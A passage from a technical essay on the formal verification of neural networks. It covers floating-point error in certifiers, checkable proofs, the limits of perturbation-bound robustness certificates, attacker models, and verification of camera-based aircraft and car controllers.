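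In the pedestrian example from the previous section, the lead was 0.5 and L was √10. If E₁ and E₂ were each one millionth, the certified radius would shrink by less than a millionth. In real networks, worst-case error bounds build up from layer to layer and can shrink the radius much more. With these bounds included, the share of certified test images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a double-precision run before deployment tightened the bounds and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and at the normal radii it certified nothing for the altered networks.

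The underlying bound on a sum's rounding error holds for every order of addition, so it avoids much of the difficulty Szász and colleagues describe. It does not yet cover merged layers or hardware with special routines.

### Fixing the arithmetic

Engineers can instead make the running network more predictable by fixing the precision, the order of operations and the algorithm for each layer, and have the verifier model exactly that environment. The network then runs more slowly than it would if the software chose these settings. Engineers would also have to verify it again after changing the chip or the library, and perhaps the number of images processed at once.

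Ideally, engineers would directly verify the code that runs the network, but the tools for this aren't ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of them, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

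Quantized networks, which store numbers with few bits, often as 8-bit integers, offer another solution. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. A good conversion keeps most of the original accuracy, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. But it produces a different network, so a proof about the original doesn't carry over. Engineers have to verify the integer version, using different methods from those in mainstream verifiers.

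### Proofs that another program can check

None of this protects against bugs in the verifier itself. To catch errors they cause, some verifiers write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. A counterexample needs no such proof, since anyone can run the network on it. To prove that no counterexample exists, the verifier records how it split the problem into cases and why each case is impossible.

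*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains what such a reason looks like. Suppose one case requires a ≤ 1, b ≤ 2 and 2a + b ≥ 5. Twice the first inequality plus the second gives 2a + b ≤ 4, which contradicts the third. The verifier only has to record the multipliers 2 and 1, and the checker repeats the sum. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that any bounds derived from the ReLUs are correct.

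*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes recording the multipliers as exact fractions, so that engineers need not trust the verifier. Exact checking is slow, and the proofs can be enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that verifiers have to switch off some of their optimisations while they write proofs. Isac and colleagues remove steps that the final proof doesn't need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer. A checked proof makes the first premise much safer, but if the proof is about a network of exact real numbers, it doesn't make the second premise any safer.

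### Keeping one specification

People can also introduce errors when they write the same property several times for different tools. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, presents a language that lets users write the property once. Its compiler translates the property into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs about the rest of the system.

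In the crosswind example, the engineer writes the property in metres, but the network receives positions rescaled from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1, so Vehicle converts the limit of 3.25 metres to 0.90625 in the verifier's queries. An engineer who made a mistake converting it by hand could end up with a valid proof of the wrong property. Vehicle's authors have proved that its translations for training and verification are correct, but they have not proved this for its translation for the proof assistant. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle from one proof assistant to four.

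Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network after verification, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proof assistant rejects the old result. The fingerprint cannot detect differences in arithmetic. Vehicle treats every network as a function on real numbers, and the Vehicle paper calls the mismatch with floating-point networks an open problem.

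## What a perturbation bound covers and what it leaves out

A perturbation bound, the most common guarantee about neural networks, does little to establish the third and fourth premises. Suppose the first two premises hold for a pedestrian detector with a bound of radius ε around each photograph in a collection. The third premise still requires the camera to deliver images within ε of those photographs, and the fourth requires the label to be right for whatever was in front of the camera.

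### Stable, correct, secure and safe

People often run together four claims about a classifier:

- The prediction is stable: no change smaller than ε alters the label.
- The prediction is correct: the label matches what is really there.
- No attack succeeds: nobody can make the classifier give a wrong label on purpose.
- No hazard arises: the whole system stays out of states that can lead to harm.

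A certificate establishes only stability. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. It is perfectly stable but as useless as the network that always outputs "weak left". Cullen and colleagues describe a version for randomized smoothing, in which the classifier picks one fixed label 75% of the time, whatever the picture shows. If that label is "dog" and σ is 0.5, the formula given earlier certifies every picture as a dog, with a radius of about 0.34.

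Published results tend to hide the difference between a stable prediction and a correct one, because certified accuracy counts only certified predictions that match the image's label. A car on the road has no labels to check its predictions against, so *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes certification on a test set from certification at run time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a run-time system that uses a prediction if it comes with a certificate and abstains otherwise. In that paper's ImageNet experiment, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but certified accuracy was only 56.08%. If certified accuracy has its usual meaning there, about one in five of the certified predictions was wrong.

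A correct classification also doesn't guarantee safety, as the icy road example showed, and some errors don't make the car unsafe. For example, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still brake.

### When the right answer changes inside the bound

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways in which a classifier can fail near an input that it labels correctly. Both involve a change of at most ε:

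- In a sensitivity error, the classifier's label changes although the content of the image does not.
- In an invariance error, people would now give the image a different label, but the classifier's label stays the same.

A perturbation bound rules out sensitivity errors. But if the right answer changes anywhere within ε, the same bound guarantees an invariance error there.

The experiment used MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training digits with other labels for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved each pixel of the test digit towards the match by up to 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the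 automatically altered digits and 88% of the handmade ones.

Tramèr and colleagues showed these images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatic images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the network had kept its original answers even though the digits had changed.

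Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that shows how a network can be this stable. It first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Black pixels that brighten to 0.4 still round to black, so the output stays the same even when a person can see that they form a new grey stroke.

A change of 0.4 is very large, equal to 102 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The certificates for CIFAR-10 in the earlier table cover 2 or 8 steps. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that changes of 25 steps can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, so invariance errors are probably rare at 8 steps. Bounds on ℓ2 distance are riskier, because the whole permitted change can be concentrated in a few pixels. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers eight pixels, with three colour values each, and is darker than the road by a tenth of the scale in each value. Erasing the pedestrian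 takes an ℓ2 change of 0.1 × √24 ≈ 0.49, which is within the radius of 0.5 that researchers often report.

Picking a smaller ε doesn't fully solve the problem. For every image there is a smallest change that turns it into a picture of something else. A bound larger than that change forces invariance errors, while a smaller one still lets the network fail on larger, harmless changes, such as shifting the picture sideways by a pixel. Training against small changes can also make a network ignore features that matter. On the automatically generated images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network matched people's labels 51% of the time. Two networks hardened against changes to every pixel matched them 8% and 16% of the time.

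One remedy is to use a distance aligned with human judgement, but Tramèr and colleagues prove (Lemma 4) that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. They call a distance aligned if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. Given an aligned distance, we can take one labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest example. The example of the right class is always nearest, so this classifier never makes a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between any others.

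So anyone who could write down the ideal distance would no longer need the neural network. But alignment is more than an engineer needs to certify one photograph. Any region around the photograph in which the right label can't change is enough, and a small pixel bound often provides one. The lemma shows only that we shouldn't expect a single distance formula whose regions contain all the harmless changes and none of the harmful ones. Replacing the formula with a second neural network that measures similarity doesn't help much because, as Mangal and colleagues point out, an attacker might fool both networks at once.

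### Certificates on wrong labels

The small pedestrian network from earlier has a Lipschitz certificate of radius 0.158 at the input (1.0, 0.2), where its output y is positive, meaning "pedestrian". If an attacker changes x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6, then y = 2 × 0.4 − 1.6 + 0.1 = −0.7, the label becomes "no pedestrian", and the certified radius rises to 0.7 / √10 ≈ 0.221. A system that accepts only predictions with a radius of at least 0.2 would therefore abstain on the original input and accept the wrong label for the attacked one.

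Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that an input can have a certificate whether its label is right or wrong, so a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with the input. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake, but if the current label is wrong, the nearest change may be back to the right one. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, found that real classifiers could give certificates to wrongly labelled images. On CIFAR-10 these certificates were larger on average than those of natural images, but on ImageNet this was true only at the lowest noise level.

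Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes a run-time check at radius ε is not an adversarial example. This does not contradict the theorem above, because it assumes that the attacker moved the input by at most ε. Under that assumption, the original input lies inside the certified region, so the attacker has not changed the network's label. The assumption fails in the example above, where the attacker moved the input by 0.4, twice the radius that the system checks. Even when the assumption holds, if the network mislabeled the original input, the theorem only guarantees that the perturbed input gets the same wrong label.

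Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable information. That seems too strong. A missing certificate may mean very little, because incomplete verifiers fail to certify many stable inputs. A certificate can also be statistical evidence that a label is right. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at inputs where they were locally robust. The strength of this evidence depends on the network and the images, so engineers have to measure it.

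### Which attackers keep to small changes

Security was the usual motive for studying perturbation bounds. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would limit themselves in this way. They sorted attackers by what they can get away with:

- Indistinguishable changes: people must be unable to tell the altered input from the original.
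- Content-preserving changes: the alteration may be obvious, but the content must survive. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a screen, because the viewers don't mind.
- Non-suspicious inputs: anything will do if it looks ordinary, such as a disguise that a security guard wouldn't notice.
- Content-constrained inputs: the attacker builds the input from scratch around a payload, as senders of spam do.
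- Unconstrained inputs: nobody is watching, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Perturbation bounds come closest to covering indistinguishable changes, the only case for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real example. In their best-known illustration, an attacker could far more easily put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down than alter it so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, as many papers imagine. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs even if nobody attacks one.

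Small distances also match poorly with what people fail to notice. Moving a picture by one pixel is almost invisible, yet along any sharp edge between black and white it changes pixels by the full 255 steps. Brightness is another example. Cullen and colleagues derive how a bound in one distance converts into another: an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers a simultaneous change to all d numbers only if each changes by no more than r / √d. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the square root of that is about 388. A radius of 1.0, the larger of the two in the earlier table, therefore covers a change of 1/388 in every value, which is about two thirds of one step. If someone brightens the whole photograph by a single step, the certificate no longer applies. (The label may well stay the same, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.)

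Gilmer and colleagues also propose a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an image that the classifier gets wrong. Training a network to be certifiable often makes this attack easier, because the network makes more mistakes on unaltered images. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared training methods on the same network design. With standard training, the network mislabelled 8.73% of CIFAR-10 test images, while the most accurate version trained to be certifiable at 8/255 mislabelled 45.72%.

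Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with this part of their paper. Attackers care less about how many errors exist than about how easily they can find and repeat them, so Goodfellow thinks designers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a network accordingly. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened network was better than an ordinary one only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time. A spam filter easily meets that threshold, but the rate would be astonishingly high for a pedestrian detector, whose designers should worry more about ordinary errors.

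### Fog, snow and unfamiliar places

Most dangerous changes to a camera image happen without an attacker. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) reports that networks trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. A certificate might still be useful for these corruptions if certified networks handled bad weather better than ordinary ones.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested smoothed classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 simulated corruptions at five levels of severity. They measured the average certified radius, counting it as zero for a wrong label. The average fell by up to 54% in the group of corruptions that contains fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast. The classifiers did much better on fine-grained disturbances such as random noise. This is unsurprising because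 their training images contained random noise, which varies from pixel to pixel, whereas fog changes whole regions together. Networks without certificates still labeled the corrupted images well, so the images were not too difficult to classify. But the average combines two effects, shorter radii and more wrong labels, so it doesn't show how often the certified classifiers failed.

Mao and colleagues measured accuracy directly, on MNIST digits with 15 corruptions. Compared with standard training, certified training made networks much more accurate under many corruptions but greatly reduced their accuracy under others, including changes in brightness. A network's rank in certified accuracy poorly predicted its rank in accuracy on corrupted images. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

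Their scores are ratios of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on clean ones, which makes networks that were inaccurate to begin with look better than they are. The certified CIFAR-10 network is 54.28% accurate on clean images. Even if fog had no effect on it, an ordinary network with 91.27% clean accuracy would have to lose two fifths of its accuracy before it did worse. Heavy corruption can cause losses that large, so the certified network might sometimes be more accurate, but a good ratio is not enough to show that it is.

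Simulated fog may also be a poor substitute for real fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that methods that protect networks against synthetic image changes gave little or no consistent benefit against natural ones.

However, *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) found that both measured and certified robustness carried over when networks trained on several types of image were tested on a type they had not seen. By contrast, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness varied between networks trained from different random starting points by more than many of the improvements that papers report. A network that did unusually well on one MNIST test set tended to do well on another, but the correlation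 was weak for images of frost on Mars. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which improves on the best methods of certified training, lists among its limitations that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness to other changes, or even to the same small changes when the images themselves are very different.

Even the favourable result shows only that the network's label is stable around new inputs. To establish the third and fourth premises, an engineer needs to know that the label is correct, and a certified radius is a poor predictor of whether it is.

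### The case for certifying small changes

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers don't confine themselves to small changes. They defend the bounds as a minimum requirement because a network that fails when pixels change imperceptibly isn't fit for critical use. They also see such failures as a sign that the network relies on the wrong features. If imperceptible noise makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, it can't be recognising pandas the way people do.

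Certification also ends a long cycle in which researchers propose a defence, others break it, and someone proposes a new one. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 defences to be weaker than first reported. A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, no attacker who stays within ε can push a network's accuracy below its certified accuracy on a test set.

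The theorem assumes that no change within ε alters the right answer. On MNIST, changes within ε = 0.4 can alter the correct digit, which is how a network with a guaranteed accuracy of at least 87% could score 12%. The assumption is much more plausible for photographs at ε = 2/255, and there the proof guarantees a minimum accuracy that testing alone could not.

Mangal and colleagues also deny that robustness must reduce accuracy. If images with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart, then some function is perfectly accurate, robust, and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound. Nobody knows how to train a network to compute this function, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that computing it may require a much larger network. The error rates in *CTBENCH* show how much accuracy networks lose when current methods train them to be certifiable.

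Cullen and colleagues, writing two years later, agree with the reply that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. But they worry that words like "certified" and "guarantee" will lead companies to drop other precautions, a result they call "security theater". They offer no study of actual users to support this prediction. They are also objecting to how people describe certificates, so an engineer who treats a perturbation bound as a minimum condition, and separately checks accuracy in fog, can accept both sides' claims.

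Meeting a perturbation bound is a minimum condition for safety, so failing it reveals a defect, but passing it does not show that a system is safe. Engineers should fix a detector whose label flips when each pixel changes by one step, but even a detector without that defect may still miss every child in a grey coat.

### Bounds that match a physical quantity

Pixel distance doesn't measure any particular property of a street. Some networks instead take a few physical measurements as input, such as the five in ACAS Xu or the position readings in the crosswind example. A bound on the change in one of these measurements can be a bound on sensor error, in metres or degrees.

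Suppose a radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with an error of at most 0.5 metres, and the network must output "brake" whenever the true distance is 30 metres or less (both figures are invented). The third premise now rests partly on the claim that the radar's error stays within 0.5 metres, which engineers can test by comparing its readings with distances measured by tape.

Local robustness is still the wrong property to prove. True distances of 29.8 and 30.2 metres can both produce a reading of 30.0, so if "brake" were wrong at 30.2, no network could be right in both cases. The engineer has to allow some early braking, and can then prove that the network outputs "brake" for every reading from 0 to 30.5. This covers every case where the car must brake, because the reading is at most 30.5 whenever the true distance is 30 metres or less. However, the car will sometimes brake at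 31 metres.

When several sensors each have their own maximum error, the right region is a box with a different width in each direction. After rescaling, this is an ℓ∞ bound, which verifiers handle well. Even for images, researchers can sometimes bound a physical quantity instead of the pixels. Mangal and colleagues mention rotation certificates that limit the angle, and an engineer can at least measure how far a camera mount can twist.

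The radar example assumes that errors never exceed 0.5 metres, which may not hold in practice. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, about one reading in 1.7 million is off by more than 0.5 metres. At 20 readings a second, that happens about once a day. Mud on the radar or a reflection from a bridge can cause much larger errors, which may put the reading far outside the region where the proof guarantees the right answer.

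## Perception: stating what an image means

A radar reading is a distance in metres, so an engineer can write down which readings require braking. But no formula specifies which images show a pedestrian or a runway, so the fourth premise, that the output is correct for the scene, is very hard even to state. Katz, Corso and colleagues point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) that for an aircraft that steers by camera, we would have to define every image that looks like a runway.

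Researchers get round this by starting from a scene, described by a few numbers such as the aircraft's position and heading, and modelling the images it can produce. The right answer is then known from the start. But the proof covers a real camera only if the modelled images include those the camera produces, so the specification gap moves to the model of the camera and its surroundings.

### Changing a real photograph

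The simplest such model applies a formula to one labelled photograph. One formula brightens the photograph by adding the same number b to every pixel, and another rotates it by a chosen angle. The verifier treats the formula as an extra first layer of the neural network, with b or the angle as its only input.

Suppose the small pedestrian network from earlier receives the input (1.0, 0.2). If brightening adds b to both values, their difference stays the same, so h₁ is still 0.8, while h₂ rises to 1.2 + 2b. The output is y = 1.6 − (1.2 + 2b) + 0.1 = 0.5 − 2b, which means "pedestrian" as long as b is less than 0.25. If the two values can change independently, the guarantee holds only for changes of less than 0.125 to each, because lowering x₁ while raising x₂ reduces y more than raising both. An engineer who rules out changes that brightening can't cause can therefore guarantee the output for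 twice as much brightening.

As with a pixel bound, the label has to be correct, and the change to the image must not change the correct answer (a 6 turned upside down is a 9). The formula also has to resemble how images change outdoors. Dusk doesn't darken a street evenly, and rotating a flat picture doesn't show what a moving camera would see behind a parked van.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, apply the idea to networks that steer. They map the system's state to images and use geometric changes to represent uncertainty about what the camera sees. This lets them use tools designed for controllers that receive a few measurements instead of a picture.

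### Drawing the scene from its geometry

If engineers know the shape of everything in view, they can calculate the image. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears f × X / Z metres from the centre of the sensor, where f is the focal length in metres. With f = 0.4 metres, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 8 millimetres from the centre when it is 1,000 metres ahead, and 16 millimetres when it is 500 metres ahead.

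In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) turned this calculation into a ReLU network with weights set by hand. They modelled the runway as two parallel edge lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, each either on or off. For every pixel, the network checks whether a runway line crosses any of the pixel's four sides, which takes about 35,000 ReLUs for the whole image. A ReLU network can't divide by Z exactly, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway appear in the image.

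They joined this camera network to a landing controller with two layers of 128 neurons. An ordinary verifier analysed the pair, taking 76 seconds on average for each small region of states. They report that the controller keeps the modelled aircraft out of a region they had marked unsafe over the next 20 time steps. The result assumes a noiseless camera and a world that contains only two lines, whereas real runways also have tyre marks, numbers, lights and grass.

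Later work by the same group relaxes some of this. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, estimate a camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, and certify a maximum error. The bound holds under three conditions:

- The whole object is in view.
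- The image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise.
- Camera positions that produce the same image are close together. A square sign violates this, because it looks the same after a quarter turn, so the engineer has to exclude some orientations.

Everything else in view counts as clutter, and the guarantee doesn't require knowing its shape. In this model, clutter can add marks to the image but can't hide the object, so the guarantee doesn't cover a stop sign with a branch across it. Santa Cruz and colleagues also tested the method on images of a traffic sign from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. The errors were consistent with the certified bound. This is one of the few tests on real images in this line of research, though it used only one sign.

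Most scenes don't consist of flat objects with published dimensions. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) work with scenes that a computer has reconstructed from photographs as a cloud of up to 750,000 soft coloured blobs. For a camera that might be anywhere within a range of positions, such as along a 10-centimetre slide, they calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. The hard part is determining which blob is in front, because the order can change as the camera moves. A careless calculation counts several blobs as frontmost at once, which can push a pixel's upper bound to white. The finished bounds contain every image of the reconstruction from those camera positions, but they don't account for changes to the real scene after the photographs were taken, such as a newly parked car.

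### Learning to draw the images

Katz and colleagues let a neural network learn the camera's behaviour from examples. Their aircraft is a Cessna that taxis at 5 metres per second down a runway at Grant County International Airport, steered by a network that estimates its position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of the runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course. They cropped each image and shrank it to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
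2. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One part, the generator, draws images, and the other tries to distinguish them from the simulator's. The generator receives the position, the heading and two extra numbers that account for other variation, mainly which part of the dashed centre line is in view.
3. They trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the first one, because most verifiers could not handle the original design.
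4. They connected the simpler generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs, whereas the steering network alone has 128.
5. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each one. From these bounds they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it stays on the runway. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Both results are proved for every image the generator can produce.

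The simplifications were severe. The original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] after noticing that the generator often produced faulty images near the extremes. That was sensible, but it shows how directly the generator determines what the proof covers.

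To check the generator, they used an optimiser to find the closest image it could produce to each of the 10,000 training images. In the worst case, the two differed by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The check also exposed a bad generator, trained differently, that had learned to produce only the stretches between the painted dashes. Its images were much further from the simulator's. A proof that used it could still have been valid, but only for a runway with no dashes.

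The check compares the generator only with its training images. Images from another runway, or from the same runway in the rain, could be much further from anything it generates, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images, because the steering network might respond differently to a training image than to the closest generated one. Adding a perturbation bound around each generated image would help, and Katz and colleagues suggest doing this.

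Recent work has moved to harder scenes. In an emergency-braking benchmark from Cai and colleagues, a network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a simulated camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second network sets the brakes 20 times a second. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced the GAN with a generator whose extra inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting. An engineer can then see which conditions a proof covers, whereas a GAN's extra numbers have no direct physical meaning. (They call the generator a world model, though it only draws the image for a given state and doesn't predict what happens next.)

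The table shows the results for 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds. In a "refuted" cell, the verifier found at least one start from which the car fails to stop in time. In some of these cells, the car may be too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

| Image generator | Verification by | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
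| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The only complete result is for the GAN, which produces the least faithful images. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, its images score 0.449 against simulator images that were not in its training data. Akinwande and colleagues observe that it reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. The new colour generator scores 0.823 with fewer than 30,000 parameters, but they had not yet analysed 1,822 of its undecided cells.

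An engineer might face a similar trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification in the network that estimates distance. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues verified a version with 98,000 parameters and an average error of 0.384 metres. The benchmark's own version has 1.73 million parameters and an average error of 0.166 metres, but in about 10 GPU-hours they could prove only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the smaller version.

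All these images come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents image collections for landing systems, notes that earlier projects, including one that verified networks for locating points on the runway, typically rely on private data or a single simulator. It adds that they rarely describe their operating conditions in detail. Without that detail, nobody else can judge whether a new airport falls within those conditions.

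### Measuring the errors instead

Engineers can avoid modelling images by measuring how wrong the network's estimates are and proving that the rest of the system tolerates errors of that size. The network can then be as large as they like, because the proof doesn't depend on its internal structure.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simulated car that keeps to its lane. A network called LaneNet processes images of 512 by 256 pixels, and the software uses its output to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. For each part of the state space, Hsieh and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values. They then calculated how far an estimate could differ from this prediction before the car might violate a safety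 condition, and set the permitted error just below that limit. A program-analysis tool confirmed that the control software is safe with any error in the permitted range.

The remaining step is to measure how often the real network's estimates stay within the limit. In some conditions more than 90% of the sampled estimates did, but in others the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating this percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because they chose how to sample the conditions, which may occur in different proportions on real roads. An estimate outside the limit also doesn't necessarily cause an accident.

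Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate a probability of failure directly. They studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. They ran it on 11,108 colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. In 7,035 of the images the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet's estimate was in the right category for 4,748 of these, in one wrong category for 2,139 and in the other for 148, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. In the analysis, a table of such probabilities replaces the camera and the network. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chance of reaching a given state, then works out how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

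The answer is exact for the table, which is itself an estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals. They could do so for only four time steps within a two-hour limit, and they ignored errors that never occurred in the data. The method assumes that the images are a representative sample and that conditions stay the same.

It also draws a fresh error from the table at every step, while real errors tend to persist because consecutive images look alike. Suppose (with invented figures) that the network is wrong 10% of the time and three wrong estimates in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, any three consecutive steps have a 0.1% chance of causing this. If the errors come from a shadow that lasts several seconds, the chance could be close to 10%.

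Lighting has just such an effect on TaxiNet. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91.25% accurate in bright images and 53.87% accurate in dark ones. With a separate table for each, they calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 time steps, given at least a 90% chance that it starts centred and straight:

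| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

An engineer with only the combined table would overestimate the danger in daylight by a factor of ten and badly underestimate it in the dark. Separate tables for daylight and darkness solve this, but someone had to identify lighting as a relevant condition first. Rain, snow and a dirty lens would each need their own images and table.

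Unlike the other studies, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds an error model, uses it to prove safety, and then checks the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. This check can't prove that the error model is right, but it can show that the model is wrong before the mistake causes a failure in flight.

Error tables are closer to current engineering practice than the other approaches. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that assurance of a neural network often amounts to testing it on images held out from training. The aviation software standard DO-178C states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. A system-level proof makes better use of the test results but can't make them more representative.

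### A truck on the runway

Suppose a maintenance truck has broken down on the runway, and none of the models includes trucks. The truck might cause an accident by making the network estimate the aircraft's position incorrectly. Or the network might estimate the position perfectly and still steer the aircraft into the truck.

Brightening or rotating a photograph of an empty runway never adds a truck to it. *NNLander-VeriF* models a world that contains only two lines, so its proof does not restrict what the controller does when it receives a picture of a truck. A generator trained on empty runways probably won't produce trucks either, and the check by Katz and colleagues wouldn't reveal the omission, because the training images have no trucks in them. TaxiNet's table records errors on images from Boeing, and if none of those showed a truck, we can't learn from the table how the estimates change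 when one appears.

Santa Cruz and colleagues come closest to handling the truck on the runway, because their method can treat it as clutter. If the truck leaves the runway markings fully visible and the other conditions hold, the error in the aircraft's estimated position stays within its bound. The aircraft may still hit the truck, because the method estimates only the aircraft's position and doesn't check what else is on the runway.

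It is worth adding trucks to the model, along with every other hazard that engineers can name, such as deer, fallen cargo or a tent blown across the airfield, but no proof shows that the list is complete. Better graphics don't solve the problem either. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that models built from separate objects may miss rare or hidden ones and that realistic images may conceal physical errors.

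### When a partial specification is enough

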